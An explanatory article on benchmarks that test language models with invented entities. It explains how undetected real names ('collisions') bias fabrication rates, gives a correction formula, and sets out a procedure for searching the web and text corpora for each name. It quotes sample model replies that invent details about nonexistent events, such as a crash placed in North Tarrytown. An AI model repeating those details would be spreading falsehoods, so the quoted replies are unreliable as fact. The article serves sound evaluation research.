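# Checking that invented entities in language model tests do not exist

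## What a test with invented entities assumes

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give fluent, detailed answers about things that do not exist. Researchers usually call this hallucination. One way to measure it is to make something up (a person, a scientific paper, a company, a law, a medical term), ask a model an ordinary question about it, and see whether the model answers as if the thing were real. An invented item is a name that testers made up and believe refers to nothing, with or without a description attached. A model's fabrication rate is the share of questions about invented items that it answers as if the item existed. Some papers call this the false acceptance rate or the hallucination rate.

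Testing with invented entities is popular partly because it needs no answer key, since the only good answer is some version of "I don't know of any such thing". But a name has to sound plausible to be worth asking about, and somebody may already be using a plausible name.

### One question and its score

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a benchmark of more than 60,000 invented items, built by recombining pieces of real names and terms. One item is "Delta Air train crash", and one question about it was where the event took place. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and also gave it the name North Tarrytown train disaster. Mistral 7B's answer described it as "not a widely known aviation incident" and then gave details of a shuttle train collision at Los Angeles airport, with a date. Qwen 3 8B's answer was that no such event seemed to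 be well documented, but it added a story about a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that briefly grounded a Delta plane.

Another language model, the judge, then reads each reply and decides whether it is an abstention. Expressing uncertainty counts as abstaining, and so does asking for context or pointing out a problem with the question. The score is

$$HR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{Abstain}(r_i)=\text{False}]$$

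where $N$ is the number of questions and $r_i$ the reply to question $i$. Gemma's reply adds one to the sum. Qwen's most likely adds nothing, derailment and all. This leniency is not trivial: when Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions by hand, 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained something false or nonexistent.

The formula does not depend on whether a reply is true. Jung and Gonen justify this with the rule that "providing any information about a non-existent concept is hallucination by definition". Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same words in *HalluLens*, an earlier benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where "any information provided is considered a hallucination". The resulting rates for the 13 models they tested ranged from 6.88% to 86.36%.

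In practice, Bang and colleagues' judge is a little more lenient than their rule. It decides whether the tested model "believes" that the thing exists. In one worked example in its instructions, a reply passes after finding nothing on an invented hermit crab species and going on to describe the real genus. A hedged reply can still fail. Claude, asked about "Koponeniella brandegeei", called it a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was about all it could confidently provide. They give this as an example of a model that is cautious but still accepts a nonexistent name.

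A test can count any information about an invented item as a hallucination because, for example, saying where a crash happened implies that it happened. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, count an output as a hallucination when at least one claim in it is false according to a chosen reference, which they call the reference world model. The implied claim that an invented crash happened is false, so nobody has to check whether it was in North Tarrytown. But if the crash did happen, that claim is true, and the verdict depends on details that nobody has checked.

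HalluLens includes a real medicine in its instructions for judging replies about nonexistent ones. A sample reply describes "Acivir Cream" as a topical antiviral for skin infections, particularly those caused by the herpes simplex virus. The sample verdict is that the model believes the medicine exists, which the benchmark counts as a failure. But the reply was right. The *Brand name* entry on Healthdirect, an Australian government-backed health site, lists Acivir as an aciclovir cream for herpes simplex infections of the lips. An April 2003 patient leaflet from NPS MedicineWise, *How does Acivir Cream for Cold Sores work?*, gives the manufacturer as Cipla Genpharm Australia.

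A collision occurs when an invented item turns out to refer to something real. A model that correctly describes the real thing is then marked as fabricating, while a model that had never heard of Acivir and admitted it would have earned credit for spotting a fake. One example in a prompt doesn't show how common collisions are, and their effect on a fabrication rate also depends on how often the model knows the real thing.

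The judge cannot catch an invented entity that turns out to exist. Jung and Gonen tell their judge in its prompt that the user's question is one "which asks about a non-existing term". The human checks on the judges don't catch this either. Bang and colleagues compared their judge with people on 440 replies and found 94.77% agreement, and Jung and Gonen had four annotators read 120 replies. In both checks, people decided whether a reply abstained and assumed that the item did not exist.

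### What "it does not exist" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

A test with invented entities assumes that nothing real matches them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which measures what models believe about real, fictional and made-up entities, lists a "Dornwick Plateau" as made-up, which assumes that no plateau anywhere has that name. A web search for each made-up name found no match, which is good evidence but not proof. The study also dropped five entities, four of them made-up, because Llama-3.3-70B, the model under test, misjudged whether they were real. That filter is reasonable for a study of beliefs but would be a mistake in a test of fabrication, because when a model takes a made-up name for real, either the name belongs to something real or the model is showing the behaviour the test is meant to count.

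The test assumes that the model's training data contains nothing about the invented entity. Whether this is true depends on the model and the text it was trained on. Jung and Gonen treated a name as nonexistent if it had no exact match in Dolma, a large open text corpus. One of the models they tested, OLMo-7B, was trained on Dolma, so finding no matches for "Delta Air train crash" comes close to showing that the name was absent from its pre-training data. The same result is weaker evidence for Gemma, because Google trained it on a different collection.

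**The name has bearers, but none of them fits the description.** One HalluLens question is about a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse. Storyhouse is also the name of a building in Chester, England, which has housed a theatre, a cinema and the city library since May 2017. The Chester building is a namesake, meaning a real bearer of exactly the same name that does not fit the item's description. Bang and colleagues say that Storyhouse is nonexistent and therefore absent from the training data. That may well be true of the Hong Kong bookstore, but the name is in use, and a model trained on web text through 2023 has very probably seen it.

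### Training data or the world

Bang and colleagues bring in training data to distinguish hallucination from factuality. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to, in training or in the prompt, and factuality as correctness against the world. Their example is a model whose training data ended in September 2023 (its training cutoff). Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo. By December 2024 the right answer was Paris, so the reply is factually wrong, but it is not a hallucination because it is consistent with the model's training data.

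Using a model's training data to decide whether an entity exists has two advantages. The model isn't marked wrong for missing what it had no chance to learn, and the training data stays fixed while the world changes. But this standard requires a search of the training data up to the cutoff, which outsiders can't do for most commercial models. The world standard requires searches of the web and of registers (lists meant to record all the entities of one kind, such as companies or species) up to the day of the test. Anyone can search these sources, though they are never complete.

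Each benchmark checks its entities against the other's standard. Bang and colleagues' standard is absence from the training data, but because training sets vary from model to model, they ask about things that exist nowhere, and confirm this with web search and databases. This assumes that nobody has written about things that never existed, though someone may have. Jung and Gonen infer that a concept doesn't exist because it is absent from a corpus, and concede that real concepts may have slipped through.

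A real entity can be absent from a model's training data. The South China Morning Post's *Cafe, bookstore, gallery* (2024) profiled a new café in Hong Kong called Ztoryhome, a name close to that of the invented bookstore. A model with a September 2023 cutoff might have no text about the café and still guess correctly that it has shelves of books and a gallery upstairs. The item has to leave the test under the world standard, because the café is a collision. It can stay under the training-data standard, which counts the answer as a hallucination even though it is correct, because the model had no information about the café and should have said so.

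Some things that don't exist appear often in the training data. No Elizabeth Bennet ever lived at Longbourn, and a search of parish records would confirm it, but a model that recounts her marriage to Mr Darcy is reporting *Pride and Prejudice* accurately. The reply meets the training-data standard but fails the world standard, applied literally with the any-information rule, unless it mentions that she is a character in a novel. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model reads a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on open-domain questions would call it correct.

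Their framework is also less strict than the any-information rule, because it has a third truth value, "unknown". If a document says that Freedonia, the country in the Marx Brothers' *Duck Soup*, is fictional and has no real capital, then a reply that names a capital is false, but a reply that gives the country's population is "unknown".

Testers do not have to settle this dispute to build a sound test set. If nothing real fits an item and no text, including novels, describes it, an informative answer is a fabrication by either standard. Meeting both conditions takes more searching and means discarding more items. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* sensibly kept fictional entities, from Holmes and Bennet to more obscure ones, in a separate category, but Llama-3.3-70B still treated one of them as about half real.

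### A name alone, or a name with its description

Personal names are the hardest to check. No public register covers everyone alive, let alone the dead, and many people leave hardly any searchable trace. First names and surnames combine freely, so a plausible full name probably belongs to someone. Failing to find anyone with the name is therefore very weak evidence that no such person exists.

A web page that names an invented person may not show that the person exists. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) documents names that language models favour when they invent people, among them Marcus Chen and Elena Vasquez, and traces them across the web. One digital agency's site carried testimonials from a Marcus Chen, chief operating officer of Alloy Health Systems, and an Elena Vasquez, brand director at Meridian SaaS, with portraits loaded from a service that generates fake user profiles. A tester who finds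 that page learns nothing about whether a real Marcus Chen exists, though one almost certainly does.

The check should cover the name together with its description. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) used GPT-5.1 to invent experts such as "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology", then checked them through author review and Google Scholar. Checking the name alone would not work, because real people surely have it, as does the main character of Shirley Jackson's novel *The Haunting of Hill House*. But if the institute does not exist, nobody can be a professor there, so looking up the institute is enough to rule out every Eleanor Vance. It helps to choose descriptions with at least one part that can be checked against a nearly complete list. However, if a description is too easy to refute, a model can reject the item from what it knows about the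 list, which is a different skill from admitting ignorance.

The description rules out real namesakes only if it also appears in the question. HalluLens states the type of thing in every question and the place in some, so the real Storyhouse, an arts centre in Chester, is a harmless namesake. Some of Jung and Gonen's questions ask only "What is X?", so any real thing called X is a collision. For example, the arts centre would be the right answer to "What is Storyhouse?"

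Jung and Gonen avoided part of the problem by leaving out names of people, for privacy reasons, when they drew on PopQA, an existing question set. Vagueness is still a risk for their other entities, because a vaguer name might describe more things. Two raters scored the invented entities at 2.64 out of 5 for specificity, against 3.62 for rare real ones.

### The check in order

1. Write every item as a name together with the description that the question will contain.
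2. Search the web and large text corpora for the exact name, alone and alongside words from the description.
3. Look the name up in the register for its kind of entity.
4. Repeat the searches for near-homonyms, real names that closely resemble the invented one in spelling, sound, word order or meaning.
5. Open every hit and decide whether it is a collision, a namesake, a piece of fiction or a machine-written trace, that is, a page or record about a nonexistent entity that a language model produced.
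6. Drop or rewrite the collisions and anything that a work of fiction already describes, and send rewritten items back to the start.
7. Record the check date, the last day on which a search for the item found nothing, and search again before testing a newer model.
8. Estimate how many real items all of these checks missed, and publish that figure next to the fabrication rate.

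## How undetected real items change the measured fabrication rate

Suppose that a test set has $N$ items, with one question about each, and that a fraction $c$ of them are collisions. A model gives informative answers to a fraction $f$ of the truly invented items and to a fraction $g$ of the collisions. The scoring rule treats all of these answers as fabrications. It therefore counts $(1-c)Nf$ answers about invented things and $cNg$ answers about real ones, and dividing by $N$ gives the measured fabrication rate $M$:

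$$M = (1-c)f + cg$$

Testers want to know $f$. The measured rate differs from it by

$$M - f = c(g - f)$$

So collisions only do damage when a model answers questions about them more (or less) often than questions about invented things. A model that answers 10% of both kinds scores 10%, however many collisions there are. But most models answer more readily about things they have read about, so the measured rate is usually too high. A tester who has estimates of $c$ and $g$ can solve for $f$:

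$$f = \frac{M - cg}{1 - c}$$

The collision share has to come from a separate audit of the items. Testers can measure $g$ directly.

### Measuring g

Testers can estimate the effect of undetected real items by asking about known real items of the same kinds as the invented ones, using the same question templates, judge and judge prompt, and counting the informative answers. The judge prompt matters because a judge told that none of the items exist may classify a hedged reply differently from one that isn't told this. The known items should be about as obscure as the real ones that the checks probably missed, such as companies or papers that a web search barely finds.

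Each model needs its own $g$. Bang and colleagues tested models on two sets of invented names. The "generated" set contains businesses, events and product brands that language models made up. For the "mixed" set, the researchers swapped words between real names of species or medicines. They also asked the models 5,000 short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951. The table gives results for six of the 13 models, in percent. The last column is what remains after subtracting abstentions and correct answers.

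| Model | Answered as if real: generated names | Answered as if real: mixed names | Wikipedia questions: abstained | Wikipedia questions: correct | Wikipedia questions: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.58 | 19.78 | 83.09 | 8.73 | 8.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.32 | 40.73 | 52.03 | 30.08 | 17.89 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.28 | 11.48 | 56.77 | 31.62 | 11.61 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13.40 | 60.49 | 56.68 | 18.96 | 24.36 |
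| GPT-4o | 18.74 | 65.89 | 4.13 | 52.59 | 43.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.98 | 94.74 | 7.77 | 17.34 | 74.89 |

If collisions were like these Wikipedia questions, $g$ would be about 96% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama-3.1-405B. The form of the question also matters a lot. When Bang and colleagues asked for paragraph-length answers about Wikipedia topics, Llama-3.1-405B abstained on only 8.93%, which would make its $g$ about 91%. Those questions also left out the more obscure pages, which accounts for some of the difference. A question like "Can you describe the printer from this brand?" is probably closer to the paragraph-length questions than to the first set, but it's better to measure $g$ directly.

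### Low scores are the most fragile

If a model answered 0.5% of questions about invented things and 90% of questions about real ones, and 2% of the test set were collisions (supposedly invented items that actually exist), its measured fabrication rate would be $0.98 \times 0.5\% + 0.02 \times 90\%$, or about 2.3%. That is more than four times the true rate and close to the 2.28% that Llama-3.1-405B, the best model in Bang and colleagues' test, scored on generated names.

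That test used 1,950 generated names. On the illustrative inputs, 39 of them would be collisions and would account for about 35 of the 45 answers counted as fabrications. A tester therefore can't tell from a score of 2.28% whether a model fabricates once in 44 questions or once in 200, unless they also know that the collision share is well below 2%. The example doesn't show that the real score came about this way, since Bang and colleagues searched the web for every generated name.

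The same collisions would hardly affect Mistral-7B's score. With a $g$ of 90%, correcting for them would lower its measured rate from 77.98% to about 77.7%. Collisions distort the score more as models improve, because $f$ falls while $g$ probably rises. A share of collisions that barely changed an older model's score can therefore account for most of a newer model's.

### When two models change places

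Collisions can also put models in the wrong order. As a second illustration, suppose that model A answers 5% of questions about invented items and 95% of questions about collisions, while model B answers 7% and 40%. Model A is better on both counts, provided that its answers about real things are mostly right. With no collisions, A scores 5% and B scores 7%. If 5% of the items are collisions, A scores 9.5% and B scores 8.65%, so B looks like the more honest model. The two scores are equal when

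$$c = \frac{f_B - f_A}{(f_B - f_A) + (g_A - g_B)} = \frac{2}{2 + 55} \approx 3.5\%$$

Collisions therefore distort the measured fabrication rate most for the kind of model that testers should prefer. Jung and Gonen describe an ideal model as one that nearly always abstains on nonexistent concepts and rarely abstains on common ones. Such a model has a low $f$ and a high $g$, so $g - f$ is large.

In Bang and colleagues' figures, a small collision share would be enough to reverse the ranking of two models. On generated names, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.58% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 7.32%, so the smaller model looks slightly better. But the smaller model abstained on 83% of the Wikipedia questions and the larger one on 52%. If we use the remaining 17% and 48% as their values of $g$, the corrected rates are equal at a collision share of about 2.4%, and above that the larger model has the lower corrected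 rate. On mixed names the two models are 21 points apart, and about two thirds of the names would have to be collisions to close that gap.

### Correcting a measured rate

In the third illustration, a model gives informative answers to 120 of 1,000 questions, for a measured fabrication rate of 12%. An audit suggests that 3% of the items, or 30, are collisions, and the model answers 80% of questions about comparable real things. So about 24 of the 120 answers were about collisions. The remaining 96 were about the 970 truly invented items, which gives a corrected rate of 9.9%.

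A 2-point error in the collision share $c$ changes the corrected rate more than a 20-point error in $g$. If $g$ were 60% or 100% instead of 80%, the corrected rate would be 10.5% or 9.3%. If $c$ were 1% or 5% instead of 3%, it would be 11.3% or 8.4%. Testers with limited time should therefore spend it on the audit. If they can't estimate $c$ precisely, they can publish the corrected rate for a range of values.

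Some of the 24 answers about collisions describe the real item correctly, and the test wrongly scores them as fabrications. Others give invented details about a real item, which is fabrication, but not the kind the test was designed to catch. If 15 were correct and 9 contained invented details, the model fabricated something in 105 of its 1,000 replies, or 10.5%. The 9.9% rate covers only the truly invented items. It is the better figure to publish as the fabrication rate because it doesn't depend on how many collisions are in the set.

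The two parts can differ a lot in size between models that know about equally much. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks about real entities from a knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave answers that matched the entity's description 38.80% of the time. But Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of its answers and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained more often. Their values of $g$ would be about 69% and 97%. So a higher $g$ doesn't always mean that a model knows more, and subtracting all the answers about collisions also removes some of Gemma's fabrications from the count. To separate the two parts, testers need an answer key for the real comparison items. Tests with invented entities otherwise don't need one, but this key only has to cover a small sample.

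### Are the missed items too obscure to matter?

Undetected real items may have little effect on the measured fabrication rate. A search would have found anything famous, so the real items it misses are mostly obscure. The model probably has no information about them and will respond to them as it does to invented items, so $g$ is close to $f$ and $c(g-f)$ is close to zero.

The objection is partly right, because a model that has read nothing about a real thing can only guess about it, as it does with an invented one. Jung and Gonen's comparison of invented and real concepts also seems to support the objection. They took real concepts from the source lists they had used to build the invented ones, and called a concept rare if it had at most 15 matches in the Dolma corpus and common if it had at least 500. They then measured how often eight models abstained on four question types and two datasets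 (one of terms and one of entities), which gives 64 settings. Abstention on nonexistent concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare concepts, but at only 0.322 with abstention on common ones.

A model that is cautious about invented things tends to be cautious about rare real ones too. This makes rank reversals less likely when the collisions are obscure, because $f$ and $g$ rise and fall together. But the correlation doesn't show how far apart $f$ and $g$ are. If abstention on rare concepts were 30 points lower than on nonexistent ones in every setting, the correlation would be 1 and $g$ would still be 30 points above $f$. Jung and Gonen report the correlation without the abstention rates on rare concepts, which the correction needs. The 64 settings also aren't independent, since each model contributes eight of them. And the correlation with common concepts may be weak partly because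 many models rarely abstain on those, which leaves little variation to correlate.

When the abstentions are sorted by type, most models abstain in similar ways on rare and nonexistent concepts. On common concepts, a larger share of the abstentions assumed that the thing exists but declined to answer the particular question, for instance because the thing has no associated date. The judge doesn't count such a reply as informative, so some models that know a collision well will receive no penalty. This is another reason to measure $g$ with the test's own questions.

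*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. A side experiment asked models about invented artworks and paper titles, then used the same question templates for real but little-known ones (works by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and papers with fewer than 50 citations). There were 50 questions of each kind. Models were clearly more likely to abstain on the invented items, and struggled with the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a little-known entity often leaves some traces in the training data, which give the model some chance of being right, so it guesses, while an invented entity leaves no consistent trace. If so, $g$ is well above $f$ even for obscure items, although many of the extra answers are wrong and so count towards the real fabrications in $g$.

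The real items that a search misses aren't always obscure. A search can also miss an item because its name is spelled differently or is in another language. HalluLens used a real cold sore medicine, Acivir Cream, as an example of a nonexistent product.

A mixture of obscure and known collisions may be the most realistic case. Suppose again that $f$ is 0.5% and $c$ is 2%, but that three quarters of the collisions are so obscure that the model treats them as invented, and it answers 90% of questions about the rest. The measured rate is then about 0.95%. An error of less than half a point would be negligible for a model that scores 40%, but it nearly doubles this model's score. The objection therefore holds for high fabrication rates but not for low ones.

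### The same problem in medical testing

Epidemiologists have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A screening test for a disease misses some cases and gives false alarms on some healthy people, so the share of people who test positive isn't the share who are ill. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review it. Let $\rho$ be the true share of people who are ill, $\rho^*$ the share who test positive, $\alpha$ the sensitivity (the chance that an ill person tests positive) and $\beta$ the specificity (the chance that a healthy person tests negative). Then

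$$\rho^* = \alpha\rho + (1-\beta)(1-\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\rho^* + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1}$$

The first equation has the same form as the one for $M$ if we treat an informative answer as a positive result in a test of whether an item is real. Sensitivity is then $g$, the false alarm rate $1-\beta$ is $f$, and the prevalence is the collision share $c$. Rogan and Gladen knew the error rates and solved for the prevalence, while a tester of language models estimates the prevalence and solves for the false alarm rate.

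The correction formula for LLM judges divides by $\alpha + \beta - 1$, which here is $g - f$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that when this number is small, the correction becomes unstable and its confidence interval can widen sharply. Solving for $f$ only requires dividing by $1-c$, which is close to 1 in any usable test set. So when $g$ is close to $f$, the collision share can't be reliably inferred from a model's answers, but the corrected fabrication rate is still stable.

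Edwards and colleagues give an example similar to the first illustration. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, less than half the measured rate, because when a condition is rare, even a 3% false positive rate produces many of the positives. The standard error of the corrected estimate was 3.7 points, largely because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, so the estimate is compatible with zero. A small audit of invented items would leave a low fabrication rate similarly uncertain.

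They also point out that some combinations of error rates are impossible given the data, because they lead to a prevalence below 0 or above 1. Similarly, $f$ can't be negative, so the collision share $c$ can't be larger than $M/g$. For Llama-3.1-405B's 2.28% on generated names, $c$ is at most 2.5% if $g$ is 90%, and at most 5.3% if $g$ is 43%. A low score from one model therefore limits the collision share of the whole set, but the limit is only as reliable as the estimate of $g$.

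The original correction can also correct for a second source of error, the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' replies, and estimate the judge's error rates from a sample labelled by people. They show that an imperfect judge pushes low rates up and high rates down. If a judge misreads 2% of abstentions as informative, a model that never fabricates gets a measured rate of 2%. Bang and colleagues' judge disagreed with people on about 5% of replies, more than twice the best model's score on generated names, though they don't say how many of the disagreements went in each direction. Testers should correct for the judge before the collisions, because the judge's errors affect every reply.

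### Wrong labels in other test sets

Every item in a test set of invented entities is labeled "does not exist", so a collision, an item that does exist, has the wrong label. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asked five crowd workers about each flagged example that they checked. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large image collection.

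Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of models on the two image sets examined closely, but the rankings were fragile. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the small model ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled examples rose by 6%. Larger models had learned to reproduce the systematic labelling mistakes, so the wrong labels raised their scores. Collisions, where a supposedly invented entity is real, have the opposite effect because they penalise a model for knowing more.

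Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two benchmarks in which systems turn plain-English questions into database queries, and found errors in 52.8% and 62.8% of the examples. They corrected a random 100 examples from one of these benchmarks, BIRD, and retested 16 systems. Ranks moved by as many as nine places in either direction, and one system rose from seventh to first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%. Some of the smaller moves could be due to which 100 examples were chosen. If testers search for each supposedly invented name, the share that belong to real items should be much lower than these error rates, but even a much lower share could reverse a two-point gap between models.

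*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated how models would have ranked if the translated test questions had contained no translation errors. The errors had lowered scores, but they affected all the models about equally, so the order barely changed (rank correlations above 0.999). Collisions would also have little effect on rankings if $g - f$ were similar across models, but the Wikipedia results above suggest that it isn't.

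Models can rank consistently across several test sets and still be ranked wrongly, if the sets share the same errors. Bang and colleagues built three sets of generated names, found that the models ranked consistently across them, and took this as a sign that their approach is valid. *SALUS* (2026), another audit of BIRD, estimated that 37% of the labels in BIRD's public development set are wrong, and found that systems with nearly equal scores came out in the same order on the public set and the hidden test set far more often than chance would predict. One explanation is that both sets contain the same kinds of error, which favor the same systems. Three sets of invented names from the same generator, checked with the same search engine, would probably have similar shares of undetected real names and produce the same wrong ranking.

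## Searching the web and text corpora for the name

The number of real names left in a test set depends first on how thoroughly the testers searched for them. A web search for an invented item should be a serious attempt to find it, and one query in one search engine is rarely enough.

### The search, step by step

The example here is Storyhouse, the Hong Kong bookstore that Bang and colleagues used as a nonexistent item.

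1. Search for the exact name in quotation marks: "Storyhouse". This finds real things that use the name on a page the engine has indexed, and novels or games in which it appears. It also brings up namesakes, such as the arts centre in Chester, and testers need to know about those before they write the question.
2. Search for the name together with its field, place or institution, here "Storyhouse" with "bookstore" and "Hong Kong". A well-known namesake can fill the first pages of results and push a small real shop far down the list, and the extra words bring it back up. Then search for the description without the name. A list of new bookshops and cafés in Hong Kong might include one whose name differs by a letter or two, like Ztoryhome. For an invented expert, look up the institution on its own as well.
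3. Try other spellings and scripts. "Story House" and "Story-House" are different strings, and an engine may not treat them as the same name. People need initials and reversed order ("Vance, E."), because reference lists print names that way. A name from a language with another script needs each common way of writing it in Latin letters. This step finds real things that the testers happened to spell differently.
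4. Search in the languages of the place. A shop in Hong Kong may have left its only online traces in Chinese, so search for a translation of the name (故事屋 means "story house") with the Chinese word for bookshop. This step matters most for small businesses, local events and anything that predates the web in a country where few people write in English.
5. Repeat the searches in a second engine that has its own index. Some search sites mostly show results that they buy from Google or Bing, so they add little. A second index finds pages that the first engine never visited or ranked too low to notice. Specialised tools belong here too, such as Google Scholar for researchers and online maps for shops without a website.
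6. Open the pages. The few lines of text under a search result may leave out the name or join words from different parts of the page. Only the page itself shows whether the name is there, what it refers to and whether that thing fits the item's description. Some pages will be misleading because a language model wrote them, which is a problem of its own.

Testers should also include some obscure real items of the same kind as controls. If the procedure misses half of the real cafés, an empty result for the invented ones is weak evidence that they don't exist. Controls also reveal broken runs, because a script that has used up its search quota may get empty replies and record "nothing found" for the real items too.

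Coined names take less work to check than personal names or names made of ordinary words. The made-up entities in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* are mostly coined words, such as Brindlemoor, Grovistal Capital and Xelytic Reasoner. Hardly any page would contain "Brindlemoor" by accident, so the first step answers most of the question, provided that the search engine doesn't replace the word with a more common spelling. Names made of ordinary words need all six steps, because most pages that contain the words have nothing to do with the item. Personal names also need all six, and even then the result is weak unless the description contains something that testers can rule out.

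### Loose quotation marks and discontinued services

Quotation marks are supposed to limit a search to pages with the exact phrase, but engines don't always apply them strictly. When Google finds no page with a quoted phrase, it often shows results for the same words without quotation marks, with a notice that it has done so. Engines also tend to ignore punctuation and capitalization inside quotation marks.

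A person will see a search engine's notice that it found no exact matches, but a script that only counts results may record ten matches for a name that has none. The testers then throw out a good item, which wastes work but doesn't distort the fabrication rate much. Leaving a real item in the test does more harm. This can happen when a script checks only page titles and search result snippets, because it will miss names that appear only in the body of a page. It's safer to download each page and search its full text for the name, ignoring capitals, hyphens and the difference between straight and curly apostrophes.

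Web checks are also hard to repeat. Checking a large test set requires a search API, which lets a program send queries and receive results, and companies change or close these services. Microsoft shut down its Bing search APIs in August 2025. Google is withdrawing whole-web search from its Programmable Search Engine, and existing users have until January 2027 to move. Testers who relied on either service can't rerun an old check in the same way, because another engine will return different pages for the same query.

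Changes in search services affect HalluLens more than a fixed test set, because Bang and colleagues designed it to generate new names for each evaluation so that models can't memorise them. Each new set has its own collisions and needs its own search. Two teams that run the same code a year apart could get different collision shares because the search service changed, and part of the difference between their models' scores would come from the search. Recording the queries, the engine, the date and the addresses of the pages found lets others see the testers' results, though it doesn't make the search repeatable.

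### Web checks in three published tests

For their generated names, Bang and colleagues started from 6 types of business, 6 types of event and 25 types of product, and combined the businesses with cities and the events with countries. To avoid favouring places that English-language books mention often, they sorted 90 cities and 90 countries into three groups by frequency and drew 20 from each. They also found that a model often recognises that names it made up don't exist, which would give it an advantage in the test. So they rotated three models (Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo), with two proposing names and the third combining the proposals. Each of the three runs produced 300 businesses, 300 events and 50 brands, for a total of 1,950 names.

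They then checked whether any of the names appeared in Brave Search API results. Their main text describes this check in one sentence, without giving the queries, the rule for a match, the number of names rejected or the share of real businesses that such a search would find.

The missing rule matters because their own example, "Storyhouse", is also the name of an arts centre in Chester that had been open for years. Searching for the name alone and rejecting every name that came up should have ruled it out. Perhaps the query included Hong Kong, or the check compared the results with the description, or the example was never checked. Each possibility implies a different collision share. A search for the name with the city would let only harmless namesakes through. If a search for the name alone failed to return the Chester centre, that would be a bad sign for the other 1,949 names.

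The choice of cities probably also lowers the search's coverage. A third of them come from the group that English-language books mention least. Including these cities makes the test fairer, but cafés there are less likely to have English-language pages, so a single English query may miss a café that exists.

*The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* uses a smaller and more varied set of inventions. Besides invented experts, it includes false claims such as "as first formalized in the 1887 Copenhagen Accords" and technical phrases such as "non-local temporal coupling" in physics and "the Mercer-Higgins exception" in ethics. The author, Rahul Baxi, doesn't report his Google Scholar queries or how many inventions he rejected.

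Google Scholar works better for some of these invented names than others. If a Mercer-Higgins exception existed in ethics, someone would probably have written a paper about it. But a treaty or an accord from 1887 could appear in archives and old newspapers and never in an academic title. "Non-local temporal coupling" is hard to check because physicists often write "nonlocal" without a hyphen, and all three words are common in the field, so a paper could easily use them together. A useful check would be to search for both spellings and read the papers to see whether the phrase has a settled meaning.

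The check also may not have covered every invented expert. Baxi describes preparing sets of inventions before the evaluation, but the interviewer, the model that questions the model under test, is prompted to create a fictional expert during the conversation. The evaluation had 360 conversations (nine models, eight concepts and five versions of the reference text). If the interviewer followed its instructions, it could have invented experts that nobody had looked up. The sample question in the prompt places Professor Eleanor Vance at Cambridge instead of the nonexistent Zurich institute. Cambridge is real and employs thousands of academics, so looking up the institution would not show that she is invented.

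*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* has the smallest set, with 47 made-up names in the final list. The researchers don't report which search engine they used, their queries or the date of the search. However, this is the only one of the three checks with a known number of rejections, which is zero.

### Searching a fixed corpus

Searching a fixed text corpus avoids the problems with search engines and APIs, since the same query returns the same results years later. It is also practical for very large sets, such as the 62,411 invented items in *PHANTOMBENCH*, which are too many to check by hand.

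Jung and Gonen recombined real names from 17 sources, including medical vocabularies, Wikipedia's science glossaries and event names in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used one method for terms and another for entities.

To invent terms, they first joined the beginning of one real word to the end of another. They split the words at common prefixes and suffixes to keep the result plausible, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". They then took real terms of up to four words and replaced the first or last half of each with real or blended words, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". After filtering, 36,901 terms remained.

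To invent entities, they looked for two- and three-word patterns that recur in names of the same kind, such as "Methods in" among conferences and "Battle for" among historical events. They combined these with rarer words or phrases from the same category to make names such as "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner". If a pattern contained a number, they replaced its digits with new ones. The category counts add up to the stated total of 25,510 entities, though the text gives 25,890.

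Both methods keep a large part of a real name, so some of the combinations are bound to be real. For example, putting a new year into a festival's name could produce the name of an edition that took place. Both methods therefore rely heavily on the filter to remove real names.

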